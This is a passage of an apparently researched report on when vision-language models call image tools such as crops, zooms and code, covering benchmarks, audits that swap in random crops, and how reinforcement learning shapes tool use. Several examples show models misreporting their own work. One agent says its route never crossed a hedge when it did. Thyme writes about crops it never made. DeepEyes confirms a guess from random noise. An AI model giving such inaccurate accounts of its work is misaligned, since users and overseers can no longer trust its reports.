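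| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% | 53 | $4.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% | 39 | $7.63 |

Code helped the models greatly, though they remained far below human performance. Claude Fable 5 went from 3 right answers to 43, so a model that declined to use its tools on these tasks would miss many questions it could have answered. Fable 5 scored well above GPT-5.5 with tools but below it without them, with 3 right answers against 9. Writing good vision code seems to be a separate skill from seeing well at first sight, although the difference between 3 and 9 is too small to say much about how the models compare without tools.

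The agents did best at comparing shapes, where a program can cut out a template, slide it across the picture and measure how well it fits. They got 43% to 66% of these items right. Following a line was much harder. Of 25 items, GPT-5.5 solved 1, Opus 4.8 solved 3 and Fable 5 solved 10. All three failed every item that asked them to count tangled loops. They averaged 34 to 53 tool calls per item, about half of them to view images, so a reluctance to use tools can't be the main explanation for these failures.

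One cause was code that failed on realistic textures. In one item, GPT-5.5 had to count the areas enclosed by a network of beads and strands on cobblestones. For a connected network, the number of enclosed areas is the number of strands minus the number of beads, plus one. The picture had 77 strands and 68 beads, so the answer was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. GPT-5.5 used the right formula and its program ran, but the program confused parts of the network with the stones and found only 67 strands and 56 beads, which gave 67 − 56 + 1 = 12.

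The agents also failed to notice such errors in their own output. In a hedge maze, a Claude agent's program classified a shadowed hedge as a path and joined two openings that are not connected. The agent drew the route on the picture, viewed it, and said that it never crossed a hedge. Zhang and colleagues argue that a glance at this drawing was enough to reject the answer, and that a model with weak perception can't tell when its code is wrong. The agent's statement sounds overconfident, but the study did not measure confidence, so it does not show whether the agents were generally overconfident.

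## Scientific images in 2026: stronger models that call fewer tools

Coding agents made dozens of tool calls per item on ActiveVision and still got many items wrong. Newer models differ widely in how long they inspect an image, and some that look briefly are as accurate as others that look longer. The clearest figures are in *VIALS-AA*, published on November 6, 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many AI models.

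The 161 questions come from *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by the data company Handshake AI. Its questions were written by 31 specialists, most with doctorates, about images that life scientists handle at work, such as protein gels, cell counts and maps of circular DNA. Other experts then checked each question by answering it independently and justifying their answer in writing, which took 16 minutes per question on average.

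### Similar scores, 3.6 times as many calls

Artificial Analysis gave models code execution and an image viewer, ran every question three times, and gave credit only if all three answers were right. Under this strict standard, a model with an 86% chance of answering each question correctly on each run would score only 64% (0.86³), if the runs were independent.

Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, answering 103 of the 161 questions correctly (64%). GPT-6 Astra answered two fewer correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, a difference of one or two questions, but Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.06 per question. Claude Opus 5.5 cost about thirty times as much and scored 61%.

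Sonnet's extra calls therefore gave it no clear advantage over GPT-6.1 Sol. But Sonnet might have scored much lower with as few calls as Sol made, and Sol might have scored higher with more. Comparing the two models can't settle either point, because they also differ in how much they can read from an image before calling a tool.

Models also differ in consistency. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly in at least one of three attempts, but Kimi was right in all three on only 45%, compared with 63% for Astra. So Kimi was right on some attempts and wrong on others for roughly 30% of the questions, and Astra for roughly 12%. A calibrated model would be unsure of its answers to these questions, and another look at the image might be worthwhile.

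### What a call means when the picture is a file

When o4-mini answered questions about three-legged chickens in ChatGPT, the picture was part of the message, so the model saw it before deciding whether to use a tool. In VIALS-AA, the picture is a file in the sandbox, and the model has to open it with a tool to see it. Any model that attempts the task should therefore make at least one call on close to 100% of questions, so that share doesn't measure the model's judgement.

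The number of calls is more informative, but it includes routine calls, since a model typically has to find the file, open it, write its answer and submit it. Suppose these steps take four calls. If one model makes 6 calls per question and another makes 3.6 times as many, or about 22, then the first makes 2 calls to look more closely and the second makes about 18, or about nine times as many. The published ratio may therefore understate how differently Sonnet and Sol inspect images.

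Tool calls also vary in size, and the number of calls can differ from the number of turns. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' explanation of its methods, defines a turn as one message from the model plus any tool calls it contains.

### Protein spot 22

Artificial Analysis published step-by-step records of several models working on the same question. The question includes a picture of a gel on which proteins are separated by weight, with heavier ones nearer the top. The model has to find the spot labeled 22 and read its weight range in kilodaltons (kDa) from the vertical axis. The right answer is 40–50 kDa. The picture is only 412 by 409 pixels, and the spot is faint.

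GPT-6 Astra checked the size of the picture, opened it, enlarged it four times and looked at the result. It gave the right answer in six turns without measuring anything. Enlarging a picture this way adds no detail, but Ge and colleagues found that it can still correct errors.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns to reach the same answer. It looked at an enlargement of the whole gel and a closer crop of the spot, measured the positions of the ladder (a column of proteins of known weight), and increased the contrast. It then calculated the weight by interpolation. On a gel, the logarithm of a protein's weight falls roughly in a straight line with distance from the top. For a spot at height y between two ladder bands at heights y₁ and y₂, with weights M₁ and M₂, the estimated weight M is given by

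log M = log M₁ + (y − y₁) / (y₂ − y₁) × (log M₂ − log M₁).

Claude applied this to four positions:

| Position | Pixels from the top | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Center of the printed label "22" | 159.0 | 53.0 kDa |
| Tip of the arrow | 168.5 | 49.7 kDa |
| Center of the faint spot | 172.0 | 48.7 kDa |
| Lower edge of the spot | 174.0 | 48.1 kDa |

By these figures, the 50 kDa level is about one pixel above the tip of the arrow and four or five pixels above the center of the spot. Even a careful measurement gives the wrong range if the model measures the label instead of the spot.

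This seems to be what happened to Grok 4.7. It viewed images 20 times over 27 turns, using grids, reference lines and labeled pixels, and answered 50–70 kDa. In its last annotated picture, it circled the printed number and the tip of the arrow, which fell exactly on its 50 kDa line. It cited the label and the arrow as evidence for its answer. Artificial Analysis concludes that Grok probably based the range on these marks rather than on the spot itself.

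Grok checked far more often than Astra, so a failure to check probably doesn't explain its error. Its later checks repeated the mistake about which mark to measure. Grok may have been overconfident that it had found the right mark, though the record includes no confidence rating. These are single runs on a question chosen to illustrate different approaches, so they don't show how often a short inspection is enough.

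### Confident without tools, thorough with them

In August, Lau and colleagues tested an earlier generation of models on the same questions, both with the picture in the prompt and no tools, and with the picture as a file in a sandbox. The scores below are averages over three runs, so they can't be compared directly with Artificial Analysis's scores. Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode are the programs that ran the models as agents. Some token counts are calculated from published ratios.

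| Model | Program | Right without tools | Right with tools | Tokens per attempt with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 24.4% | 65.8% | about 740,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 24.4% | 64.2% | about 960,000 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 20.9% | 64.2% | about 570,000 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | OpenCode | 26.5% | 60.7% | 1,600,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 26.5% | 49.1% | 165,000 |
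| Grok 4.6 | OpenCode | 20.5% | 45.8% | 382,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 26.5% | 40.4% | 47,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenCode | 21.5% | 35.2% | about 1,000,000 |
| GLM-4.6V | OpenCode | 10.8% | 7.0% | about 55,000 |

In separate runs without tools, Lau and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "likely correct". Among answers rated 4 or 5, no model was right more than 30% of the time, so the models were overconfident. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since most models' confident answers were 6 to 20 points more accurate than their other answers.

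Gemini 3.7 Flash rated its confidence at 4 or 5 on more than 96% of its answers, yet it used more tokens with tools than any other model in the test, and its accuracy more than doubled. Claude Fable 5 behaved similarly on Yasser and Abrams's chart question. If overconfidence without tools led a model to neglect them, Gemini should have been among the quickest to stop looking.

This is another reason to doubt that o4-mini's confidence explains its skipped tool calls. It doesn't refute that explanation, because the sandbox encouraged inspection. The prompt told the models that they could analyze the image with software and view cropped regions, and they had to open a file to see anything. Once a model has started using tools, it may be more likely to keep using them.

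GPT-5.6 Sol may have stopped inspecting images too soon. Without tools, it was about as accurate as Claude Opus 5. With tools in OpenCode, it used about one-sixteenth as many tokens as Opus and scored 25 points lower. In Codex, it used three and a half times as many tokens as in OpenCode and scored 8.7 points higher, which suggests that its shorter inspections had missed things it could find. But Codex and OpenCode differ in other ways, including the instructions they give the model, so the extra inspection may not have caused the whole improvement.

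More inspection did not always help. Claude Opus 5 used more tokens in Claude Code than in OpenCode and scored slightly lower, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used about a million tokens per attempt but gained only 13.7 points. Token counts are a rough guide to the number of tool calls. If the counts include the earlier steps that a model processes again on each turn, they grow faster than the number of calls.

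GLM-4.6V performed worse with tools. Without them, it made at least one error much like o4-mini's on the altered logos. When asked which features on a DNA map were at least 600 units long, it named one that is "typically" that long, but measuring the map would have given a different answer.

### Why stronger models might make fewer calls

Artificial Analysis finds that the more intelligent models in VIALS-AA tend to call fewer tools. The simplest explanation is that they see more at first glance. Astra could read spot 22 from one enlargement, so it didn't need Claude's reference lines. In that case, few calls indicate competence rather than overconfidence.

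Another possibility is that weaker models waste more calls. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, found that weaker models often repeat calls that add nothing, while stronger ones recover from early errors. A weak model could therefore make many calls because it is stuck, even if it first read the image as well as a stronger model did. GPT-5 beat o3 on VisualToolBench with fewer calls, according to Scale Labs, though it also did more in each call.

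Artificial Analysis also included some models that cannot take images as input. These models have to run programs to work out what a picture contains, which probably takes more tool calls than viewing it. If they also rank lower on general ability, they would contribute to the trend, but their results would not show how models that can see decide when to stop.

How to interpret the trend also depends on what "intelligent" means. The company's usual measure, its Intelligence Index, averages nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, most of them in text, so a model can rank high for reasons unrelated to reading gels. The trend is therefore more direct evidence that fewer calls are linked to general ability than to good vision.

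None of these explanations accounts well for the gap in tool use between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which have almost the same score. If Sonnet were stuck and wasting most of its calls, its high score would be surprising. The two companies may have trained their models into different habits, with Claude measuring things that Sol judges by eye. The traces for spot 22 show that both habits can work, though measuring takes many more tool calls.

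### UR-Bench and models that never saw the picture

An earlier study, *UR-Bench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), also took few tool calls as a sign of visual skill, but with much weaker evidence. *UR-Bench* tested models on Chinese scroll paintings, satellite images and street views far too large for a model to process at full size. The scrolls average about 48,700 by 2,800 pixels. Each question has four possible answers.

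The researchers compared two ways of answering. In one, a vision-language model received a shrunken version of the picture. In the other, a language model directed six tools that could describe sections of the picture, search the descriptions, crop, enhance, locate objects or put a question to a small vision-language model. The language model never received the picture itself, only text. The study reports the number of tool calls for the street views:

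| Model | Tool calls | Accuracy directing tools | Accuracy on the shrunken picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | Most, about 2.0 on average | 44.3% | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Second most | 40.6% | |
| Qwen3-235B | Third most | 47.4% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Below 1.0 | 44.8% | 14.1% |
| GPT-4o | Below 1.0 | 41.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 1.0 | 41.7% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Few | 27.1% | 24.6% |

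Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made few calls because of "a greater degree of internalized visual reasoning ability". But a model that receives only text cannot use its own vision, however good it is. The last column gives another reason for doubt. When Claude Sonnet 4 saw the street views for itself, it had the lowest accuracy of the eight models tested that way, and GPT-4o did little better. (Random guessing would give 25%. The researchers had used models such as GPT-4o to remove questions that were too easy on compressed pictures, which may have pushed the scores below that.)

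They also note that Gemini 2.5 Flash made few calls and did poorly. Its score of 27.1% is barely better than guessing, so it may well have answered many questions without gathering enough information. Overconfidence is one possible reason, but the study doesn't report the model's confidence. The model might also have been bad at directing the tools, or predicted that they wouldn't help much.

The averages are hard to interpret. If they are calls per question, an average below 1.0 means that a model answered some questions with no information about the picture. If they are calls per question for each of the six tools, the total could be several times higher. Either way, the three models with the most calls averaged 44.1% on the street views, while Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 averaged 42.7%, so the number of calls made little difference among these six.

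### How to tell restraint from overconfidence

Whether a model was right to stop early depends on its accuracy on the questions where it stopped early. Suppose two models each finish 100 of the 161 VIALS questions after a single enlargement, and both state 95% confidence. One is right on 95 of them and the other on 60. They make equally few calls, but only the second is overconfident, by 35 points. The two models could still have similar overall scores if the second did better on the other 61 questions.

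Accuracy after an early stop does not by itself show that more tool calls would have helped. Lau and colleagues found that even with tools, the best agent they tested got about a third of its answers wrong, and that the remaining failures were concentrated in scientific conventions and other specialist knowledge. A model that lacks this knowledge but is sure of its answer is overconfident, but stopping early did not make its answer worse.

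Artificial Analysis runs each question three times, which allows a partial check. On questions where the same model inspected the picture briefly in one run and at length in another, researchers could compare how often the short and long runs were right. This would remove the differences in difficulty between questions that distort a simple comparison of short and long inspections. However, a model may look longer in one run because it misread something at the start, as Grok may have done with spot 22, so long runs could be less accurate even if the extra looking helped.

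## Testing whether a zoom was needed and whether it changed the answer

Researchers can directly test a model's decisions about tools by running it on the same questions with and without them, then checking whether it calls tools on the questions where they improve its accuracy. Some have also replaced the crops a model requested with irrelevant ones to see whether its answer depended on what the crop showed.

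### Estimating the tool gain for one question

A model's answers vary from run to run, so estimating its tool gain on a single question takes several attempts. *OpenVisTool* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) screened 7,684 chart and table questions this way. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-Plus each attempted every question five times with image tools and five times without. The questions with large gains went into OpenVisTool-Bench, a benchmark of 559 tasks.

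One of the chart questions asks for the most frequent length of the image captions in a dataset. Qwen3.5-Plus was right in four of five attempts with tools and one of five without, so its estimated tool gain is 80% − 20% = 60 points. This is a rough estimate, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 5 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 5) ≈ 0.25, or 25 points.

Xiang and colleagues kept a question if at least one of the three models gained more than 40 points. With five attempts, that means a gain of at least 60 points. The benchmark includes only 110 of the 2,162 chart questions (5%) and 126 of the 5,522 table questions (2%), although the researchers also left out parts of one table source. Gains this large therefore seem rare on ordinary charts and tables, at least for strong models.

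Some of the questions probably qualified by luck. If a model is right half the time with or without tools, it will still score at least 60 points higher with tools in about 5% of such comparisons. With three models, the chance that at least one does so is about 16%. (The chance is much lower on questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.)

Models that played no part in choosing the questions gained much less from tools. GPT-5.5 scored 63.3% on the selected chart questions without tools and 66.6% with them, and Kimi K2.6 went from 50.9% to 64.3%. Luck in the selection explains some of this, but models also need help with different questions. On nearly all of the selected chart questions, only one of the three screening models passed the cutoff. To judge a model's decisions, researchers therefore have to estimate the gain for that same model.

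This comparison also can't detect under-use. "With tools" means that the model could call them, not that it did. Suppose a crop would raise a model's accuracy on a question from 20% to 80%, but the model never crops. It will score 20% in both conditions, and the tool will look useless. To find missed calls, researchers need a third condition in which the model has to use the tool, as in these hypothetical results:

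| Accuracy, tool off | Accuracy, tool optional | Accuracy, tool required | Calls when optional | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 80% | Nearly always | Needed call made |
| 20% | 20% | 80% | Almost never | Needed call missed |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | Nearly always | Needless call made |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | Almost never | Needless call avoided |

### Turning the tool off

In August 2026, Wang, Peng and colleagues published the most detailed audit of image tools so far, *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*. They tested six open models that can crop and zoom, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on V\*, the benchmark of small objects in large photos, and on four other sets of questions about fine detail. They intervened first on the decision to use tools, then on all the crops in a run, and then on one crop at a time.

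The first intervention replaced the prompt that describes the tools with an instruction to reason step by step and answer, and kept the model's weights and sampling settings the same. Across the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, the effect of having tools ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 21.3. The table gives the results on V\* for both interventions.

| Model | No tools | Tools | Tools, but random crops | Random crops, forced to answer |
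|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 69.6% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% |

Comparing a tool-using model with the model it was trained from can overstate how much zooming helps. In *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), DeepEyes scored 84.8% on V\* and its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 75.0%. But in the audit, DeepEyes did equally well without tools, so its training seems to have made it better at answering from the first look. Ma and colleagues also found that, in the models they studied, most of the improvement from training with a crop tool remained when they took the tool away.

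### Replacing every crop

In the second intervention, the model requested crops as usual, but the tool returned a crop of the same shape from a random place in the picture each time. The model could respond to this, for instance by requesting another crop.

Three of the models were about as accurate as before. This is unsurprising for Thyme, which made only about one call per ten questions. DeepEyes made about one call per question, so its unchanged accuracy means that the content of the crops didn't affect its overall score. In one test, DeepEyes was asked what a glove was made of. It suggested rubber, zoomed in to confirm this, received random noise instead of a crop, and wrote that the glove did indeed look like rubber.

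The other three models' accuracy fell sharply, with Mini-o3 dropping from 87.8% to 23.6%. These models often detected that a crop didn't show what they had requested, and they requested another. Mini-o3's average number of calls per question rose from 2.1 to 9.1, and it reached the 12-call limit in 85% of its runs, often without giving an answer. When Wang and colleagues made models answer at the limit, the two Qwen models regained most of their lost accuracy, but Mini-o3 regained little.

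Even with forced answers, the drop is a poor measure of how much real crops help. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.2% without any crops and 73.0% after a series of irrelevant ones, so the irrelevant crops did more harm than just withholding useful detail. The 6.9 points it gained in the first intervention are a better estimate of the benefit of real crops. Misleading crops also seem to hurt this model more than obviously broken ones. When the tool returned plain black images, it scored 61.8%, about twice its score with random crops. In one of these runs, it treated the black image as a technical fault and answered from the original picture.

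### Replacing a single crop

To find out what an individual crop contributed, Wang and colleagues interrupted the model during its work, added the marker that opens an answer, and read off the probability it gave each of the multiple-choice options. From these they calculated a probability gap:

g = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option).

The gap is close to 1 if the model is sure of the right answer and close to −1 if it is sure of a wrong one. They measured it before a call, after the real crop, and after a random crop of the same shape, averaging over three random crops. The difference between the last two is the Visual Evidence Gain (VEG):

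VEG = g(real crop) − g(random crop).

Suppose the gap is 0.20 before a call, 0.60 after the real crop and 0.35 after a random one. The real crop raised the gap by 0.40, and a random crop would have raised it by 0.15, so the VEG is the difference, 0.25. Because the text of the call is the same in both cases, this difference comes from the content of the crop.

| Result on V\* | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
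|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in the gap after the real crop | 0.412 | 0.113 | 0.200 |
| Average rise after a random crop | 0.359 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| Average VEG | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| Calls with almost no effect (VEG within 0.01 of zero) | 81% | 29% | 56% |
| Calls made when the gap was already above 0.95 | 37% | 21% | 64% |

For DeepEyes, 87% of the rise also occurred with a random crop. Qwen3-VL-8B gained essentially nothing from a random crop, so its improvement came from what the real crops showed. Nearly all of that improvement came from the 36% of its calls made when the gap was 0.95 or lower. Those calls had an average VEG of 0.55. In runs that ended in a wrong answer, however, its average VEG was −0.20, meaning the real crops moved it further from the right option than random ones did.

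The last row of the table is the most relevant to calibration. Before 64% of its calls, Qwen3-VL-8B already gave the correct option a probability above 95%. Underconfidence, which could lead a model to check answers it already had right, can't explain these calls, because the model was already almost certain. Something other than doubt about the answer, such as a habit learned in training, must have prompted many of them. Gemini 3.7 Flash also zoomed in on scientific images when it was already confident.

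### Needless and missed calls

Wang and colleagues then sorted each run into one of four groups. The first group contains runs without a call. A run counts as "Calling Without Looking" if the gap was above 0.95 before the first call, or if no crop in the run had a VEG of at least 0.01. It counts as "Looking Without Planning" if a crop helped but the model either kept calling after the gap had passed 0.95 or reached its call limit. They call the remaining runs "Calibrated", meaning that the model used its tools effectively, not that its confidence matched its accuracy.

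| Model | No call | Calling Without Looking | Looking Without Planning | Calibrated | Gain from tools, all runs | Part of the gain from Calibrated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0 points | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% | +4.4 points | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% | +6.9 points | +7.6 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% | +5.5 points | +3.3 |

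Each group's contribution to overall accuracy is its share of the runs multiplied by the average gain in those runs. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 36.2 points on the 20.9% of runs in the Calibrated group, which added 7.6 points to its overall accuracy. The other groups together reduced this gain slightly.

By this measure, between a third and three-quarters of runs on V\* contained only calls that the model didn't need or that had no useful effect. The cutoffs have little effect on this share for most of the models. When the researchers varied the 0.95 cutoff from 0.80 to 0.99, the share for Qwen3-VL-8B stayed between 67% and 72%, while Mini-o3's ranged from 33% to 44%. The models' written reasoning also fits the labels. In about 58% of the "Calling Without Looking" runs, the model had named its final answer before the first call, compared with 28% of the Calibrated runs.

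Wang and colleagues mainly conclude that the accuracy gain is concentrated in a minority of runs, but this partly results from how they define the groups. The probability gap depends on the correct answer, and a run enters the Calibrated group only if the model was not already confident in that answer and a crop moved it toward that answer. We would expect tools to help most in such runs. The size of the group is more informative, because the definition does not require it to be as small as 8% or 21%.

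The audit is much less informative about missed calls. Models made no call on 5% to 19% of the V\* questions, and having tools barely changed their accuracy on those questions. Since the models didn't crop the image in those cases, this result doesn't show whether a crop would have helped. The share of runs without a call is therefore only an upper limit on how often models should have called a tool but called none. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this limit is 5% on V\* but 30% on HR-Bench-4K, another of the benchmarks. Finding out how many of the runs without a call were mistakes would take a test in which models must call a tool.

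The grouping also covers only multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues couldn't apply the same cutoffs to VisualProbe because its answers are open-ended. Tools helped most on that benchmark, raising Mini-o3's accuracy by 21.3 points. Needless calls may be less common on VisualProbe than on V\*, where the models were right at least 80% of the time without tools.

The audit covers six models, all small and open, and tests only cropping and zooming, so its results may not carry over to rotating a page or measuring a line. Wang and colleagues suspect that the needless calls come from training that rewards only the final answer, because useful and useless calls then get the same reward whenever the answer is right. They didn't test this by training models with different rewards.

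### Accuracy by number of calls in CodeV

A simpler analysis groups answers by how many calls the model made. Hou and colleagues did this for CodeV, a 7-billion-parameter model they trained to inspect images with Python. On V\*, CodeV usually made one call. On two benchmarks with larger pictures, two calls were more common, and it made three or more on at most 1% of questions. Answers without a call were less accurate than answers after one or two calls, and further calls brought no clear gain. On HR-Bench-8K, the benchmark with the largest pictures, CodeV answered 46.1% of all questions correctly after exactly two calls, which was about two-thirds of its right answers.

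The calls may not have made the answers better. CodeV chose how many calls to make, so the same selection effect as in o4-mini's ChatGPT results could explain the difference. If CodeV cropped mainly for questions it found easy, such as those about an object's color, its answers with a call would be more accurate even if no crop changed an answer. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give CodeV the same questions again with a fixed number of calls.

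Hou and colleagues also ran two tests of the crops themselves. In the first, GPT-4o judged whether any crop clearly showed something the question mentioned. About 80% of CodeV's right answers on V\* had such a crop, compared with 57% for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel Reasoner. This standard is lenient for questions about how two objects are placed, since a crop showing only one of them counts. Thyme did worst, mainly because it called a tool in fewer than 10% of its runs. It often wrote as if it were looking at a crop it had never made, so a count of zooms based on a model's reasoning could be far too high.

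The second test replaced the crops with random ones. CodeV's written reasoning changed on 83% of questions, but its final answer changed on only 9%. DeepEyes's final answer changed on 5% and Pixel Reasoner's on 1%. CodeV often responded to a bad crop by answering without any crop, and it usually reached the same answer. So even when a model crops the right region and its reasoning changes with the crop, it may not have needed the crop to answer correctly.

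### Whether the image or the text of the call helps

If crops often make no difference, writing the call may itself be useful, because the model has to name what it is looking for and locate it. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, propose that this text provides most of the benefit of image tools. To test this, they trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 65,000 examples of tool use. One received its crops as usual. The other wrote the same kind of calls but, in both training and testing, received only a fixed text notice that the image output had been skipped.

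| | V\* | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with crops | 78.5% | 69.8% |
| Trained with placeholder text | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| Original model, answering directly | 80.6% | 73.9% |

The version without crops did about as well on V\* and slightly better on average, and it took 29% less time per question. This is good evidence that the returned images added little for this model on these benchmarks. Because this version was trained without crops, its results also avoid a weakness of tests that take crops away from a model trained with them.

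The results are much weaker evidence that the text of the call helps. The last row of the table, whose average comes from the published scores, shows that the original model was more accurate when it answered directly than either trained version was. The text therefore provided no benefit over direct answers.

In a further experiment, Shao and colleagues trained smaller versions on 9,500 examples, varying which parts of the text they kept. The model scored 77.0% on V\* with both the reasoning and the cropping code, 67.0% with only the reasoning, and 64.9% with only the code. With both removed, it scored 79.1%. The researchers explain that this last version learned nothing about tools and fell back on answering directly. That is plausible, but the full text still did no better on V\* than no text. On a benchmark of spatial questions, however, the full text raised the score from 63.2% to 70.9%.

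Shao and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash on 1,000 questions from the training data. It got 51.2% right from the question alone, 73.5% with the picture, and 73.1% with the text of the first reasoning step and the cropping code instead of the picture. The picture was the original, not the crop, so the result doesn't show that the text can replace a crop. The text also came from a model that had seen the picture, so its reasoning may have described what was there. They checked that the final answer rarely appeared in the code, but they report no such check for the reasoning.

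The audit by Wang and colleagues suggests that models differ in how much they benefit from what a crop shows. Random crops raised DeepEyes's probability gap almost as much as real ones, which fits the idea that calling the tool matters more than the image it returns. By contrast, only real crops helped Qwen3-VL-8B. The benefit also depends on the questions, because although Ge and colleagues showed that crops can provide useful information, a benchmark on which a small model gets 80% right at first glance leaves little room for them to help. Shao and colleagues limit their claim to current benchmarks of this kind and to the one model and training set they used.

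### What these tests would need on closed models

Testers can run the first intervention on any closed model whose API lets them turn a tool off, make it optional or require it. The instructions and reasoning effort should be the same in all three conditions. Five attempts per condition at each of the 928 VLMBias questions that o4-mini answered in ChatGPT would take 13,920 runs. The testers would also need a record of what each tool call did, because a model that is required to run code could print the image's size instead of zooming in.

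To replace the crops, a tester has to control what the tool returns. Wang and colleagues note that this isn't possible with the built-in image tools in o3 and o4-mini. A tester could instead supply a zoom tool like Yasser and Abrams's and have it sometimes return the wrong region. But the model might use that tool more or less often than the built-in one, so the results might not apply to the product most people use.

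Measuring the VEG of a single crop is harder. The vendor would have to reveal the probability of each answer option and let testers resume the model from the point where it made the call. Without that access, testers could return the real crop in some runs and a random one in others, then compare how often the model is right. If the model gets a question right about half the time, testers would need around 400 runs with each kind of crop to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points. Averaging over many questions would require far fewer runs per question, but wouldn't show which calls were needless.

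Users can't run any of these tests on a consumer website that doesn't let them control the tool or change what it returns. Because o4-mini is no longer in ChatGPT, nobody can now check how many of the roughly 690 questions it answered there without a tool would have benefited from one.

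## How training makes models stop using image tools or use them always

How often a model uses its tools depends heavily on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which o3 and o4-mini learned when to use theirs. Among open models, whose training outsiders can follow, reinforcement learning has made some stop zooming almost entirely and others zoom on every question. Either can happen even if the model judges its own accuracy correctly.

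### What a reward for the right answer teaches

In the simplest version, the model attempts each question several times. An attempt earns 1 point if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, whether or not it included a tool call. A widely used method called GRPO then compares the attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes every part of an attempt, including its tool calls, more likely if the attempt has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one.

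Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and zooms in on the image in four of those attempts. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Half of the eight answers are right, so the rewards have an average and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1.

| | Right | Wrong | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a zoom | 1 | 3 | −2 |
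| Attempts without a zoom | 3 | 1 | +2 |

Training makes zooming rarer on this question, but would make it more common if the two rows were swapped. If all eight answers were right, every advantage would be zero and nothing would change, so training doesn't discourage needless zooming on easy questions. This fits what Wang and colleagues suspect, that needless calls come from rewarding only the final answer.

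Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, derive an equation for an idealized form of this process. For a given question, let I be the probability that the model calls a tool, C its accuracy when it does, and D its accuracy when it doesn't. Then

rate of change of I = I × (1 − I) × (C − D).

Tool use grows during training when answers with a call are right more often than answers without one, and shrinks otherwise. This depends on the model's skill with the tool, not directly on its confidence. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time without zooming, and a good crop would raise that to 90%. If its own crops often miss and it is right only 50% of the time after zooming, it will learn to zoom less.

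A model that has nearly stopped calling a tool also recovers slowly. The factor I × (1 − I) is 0.25 when the model calls the tool half the time, but only about 0.02 when it does so 2% of the time. The model then has few calls from which to learn that the tool has become useful. In practice, what a model learns on one question also affects its behavior on others, so it may zoom less even on questions where zooming helps.

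### One reward, three tool-use rates

Hu, Lee and colleagues also ran an experiment whose results broadly fit the equation. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples with one tool call each, a second on examples with two or three, and a third on examples with at least four. All three then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only right answers. The accuracies below cover 6,431 questions from five benchmarks.

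| Calls in the examples | Tool-use rate before reinforcement learning | Tool-use rate after | Accuracy after, with tools available | Accuracy after, without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 68% | 75% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| Two or three | 59% | 21% | 67.7% | 70.6% |
| Four or more | 51% | 5% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

Before reinforcement learning, having tools lowered the second version's accuracy by 15 points and the third's by 20, which probably explains why both learned to avoid using tools. Tools made almost no difference to the first version's accuracy, and it kept calling them.

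The three resulting models have nearly the same accuracy, but they use tools on 75%, 21% and 5% of the questions. The difference comes from the examples they had seen earlier. The first model's tool calls raised its overall accuracy by just 0.02 points, so the rates alone are not good evidence that the first model was careful or the third overconfident.

### Zooming that fades as accuracy rises

In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) followed a similar decline in Mini-o3 as they trained it further on 1,200 questions about the three-dimensional layout of photos, such as whether a man is facing a dressing room or a baby. At first, it zoomed about 20% of the time on questions of this kind, far less than the roughly 90% on V\* in Wang and colleagues' audit.

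The researchers compared five ways of training the model and tested each on 5,250 multiple-choice questions. Before this training, Mini-o3 scored 54.5%.

| Training | Final tool-use rate | Accuracy |
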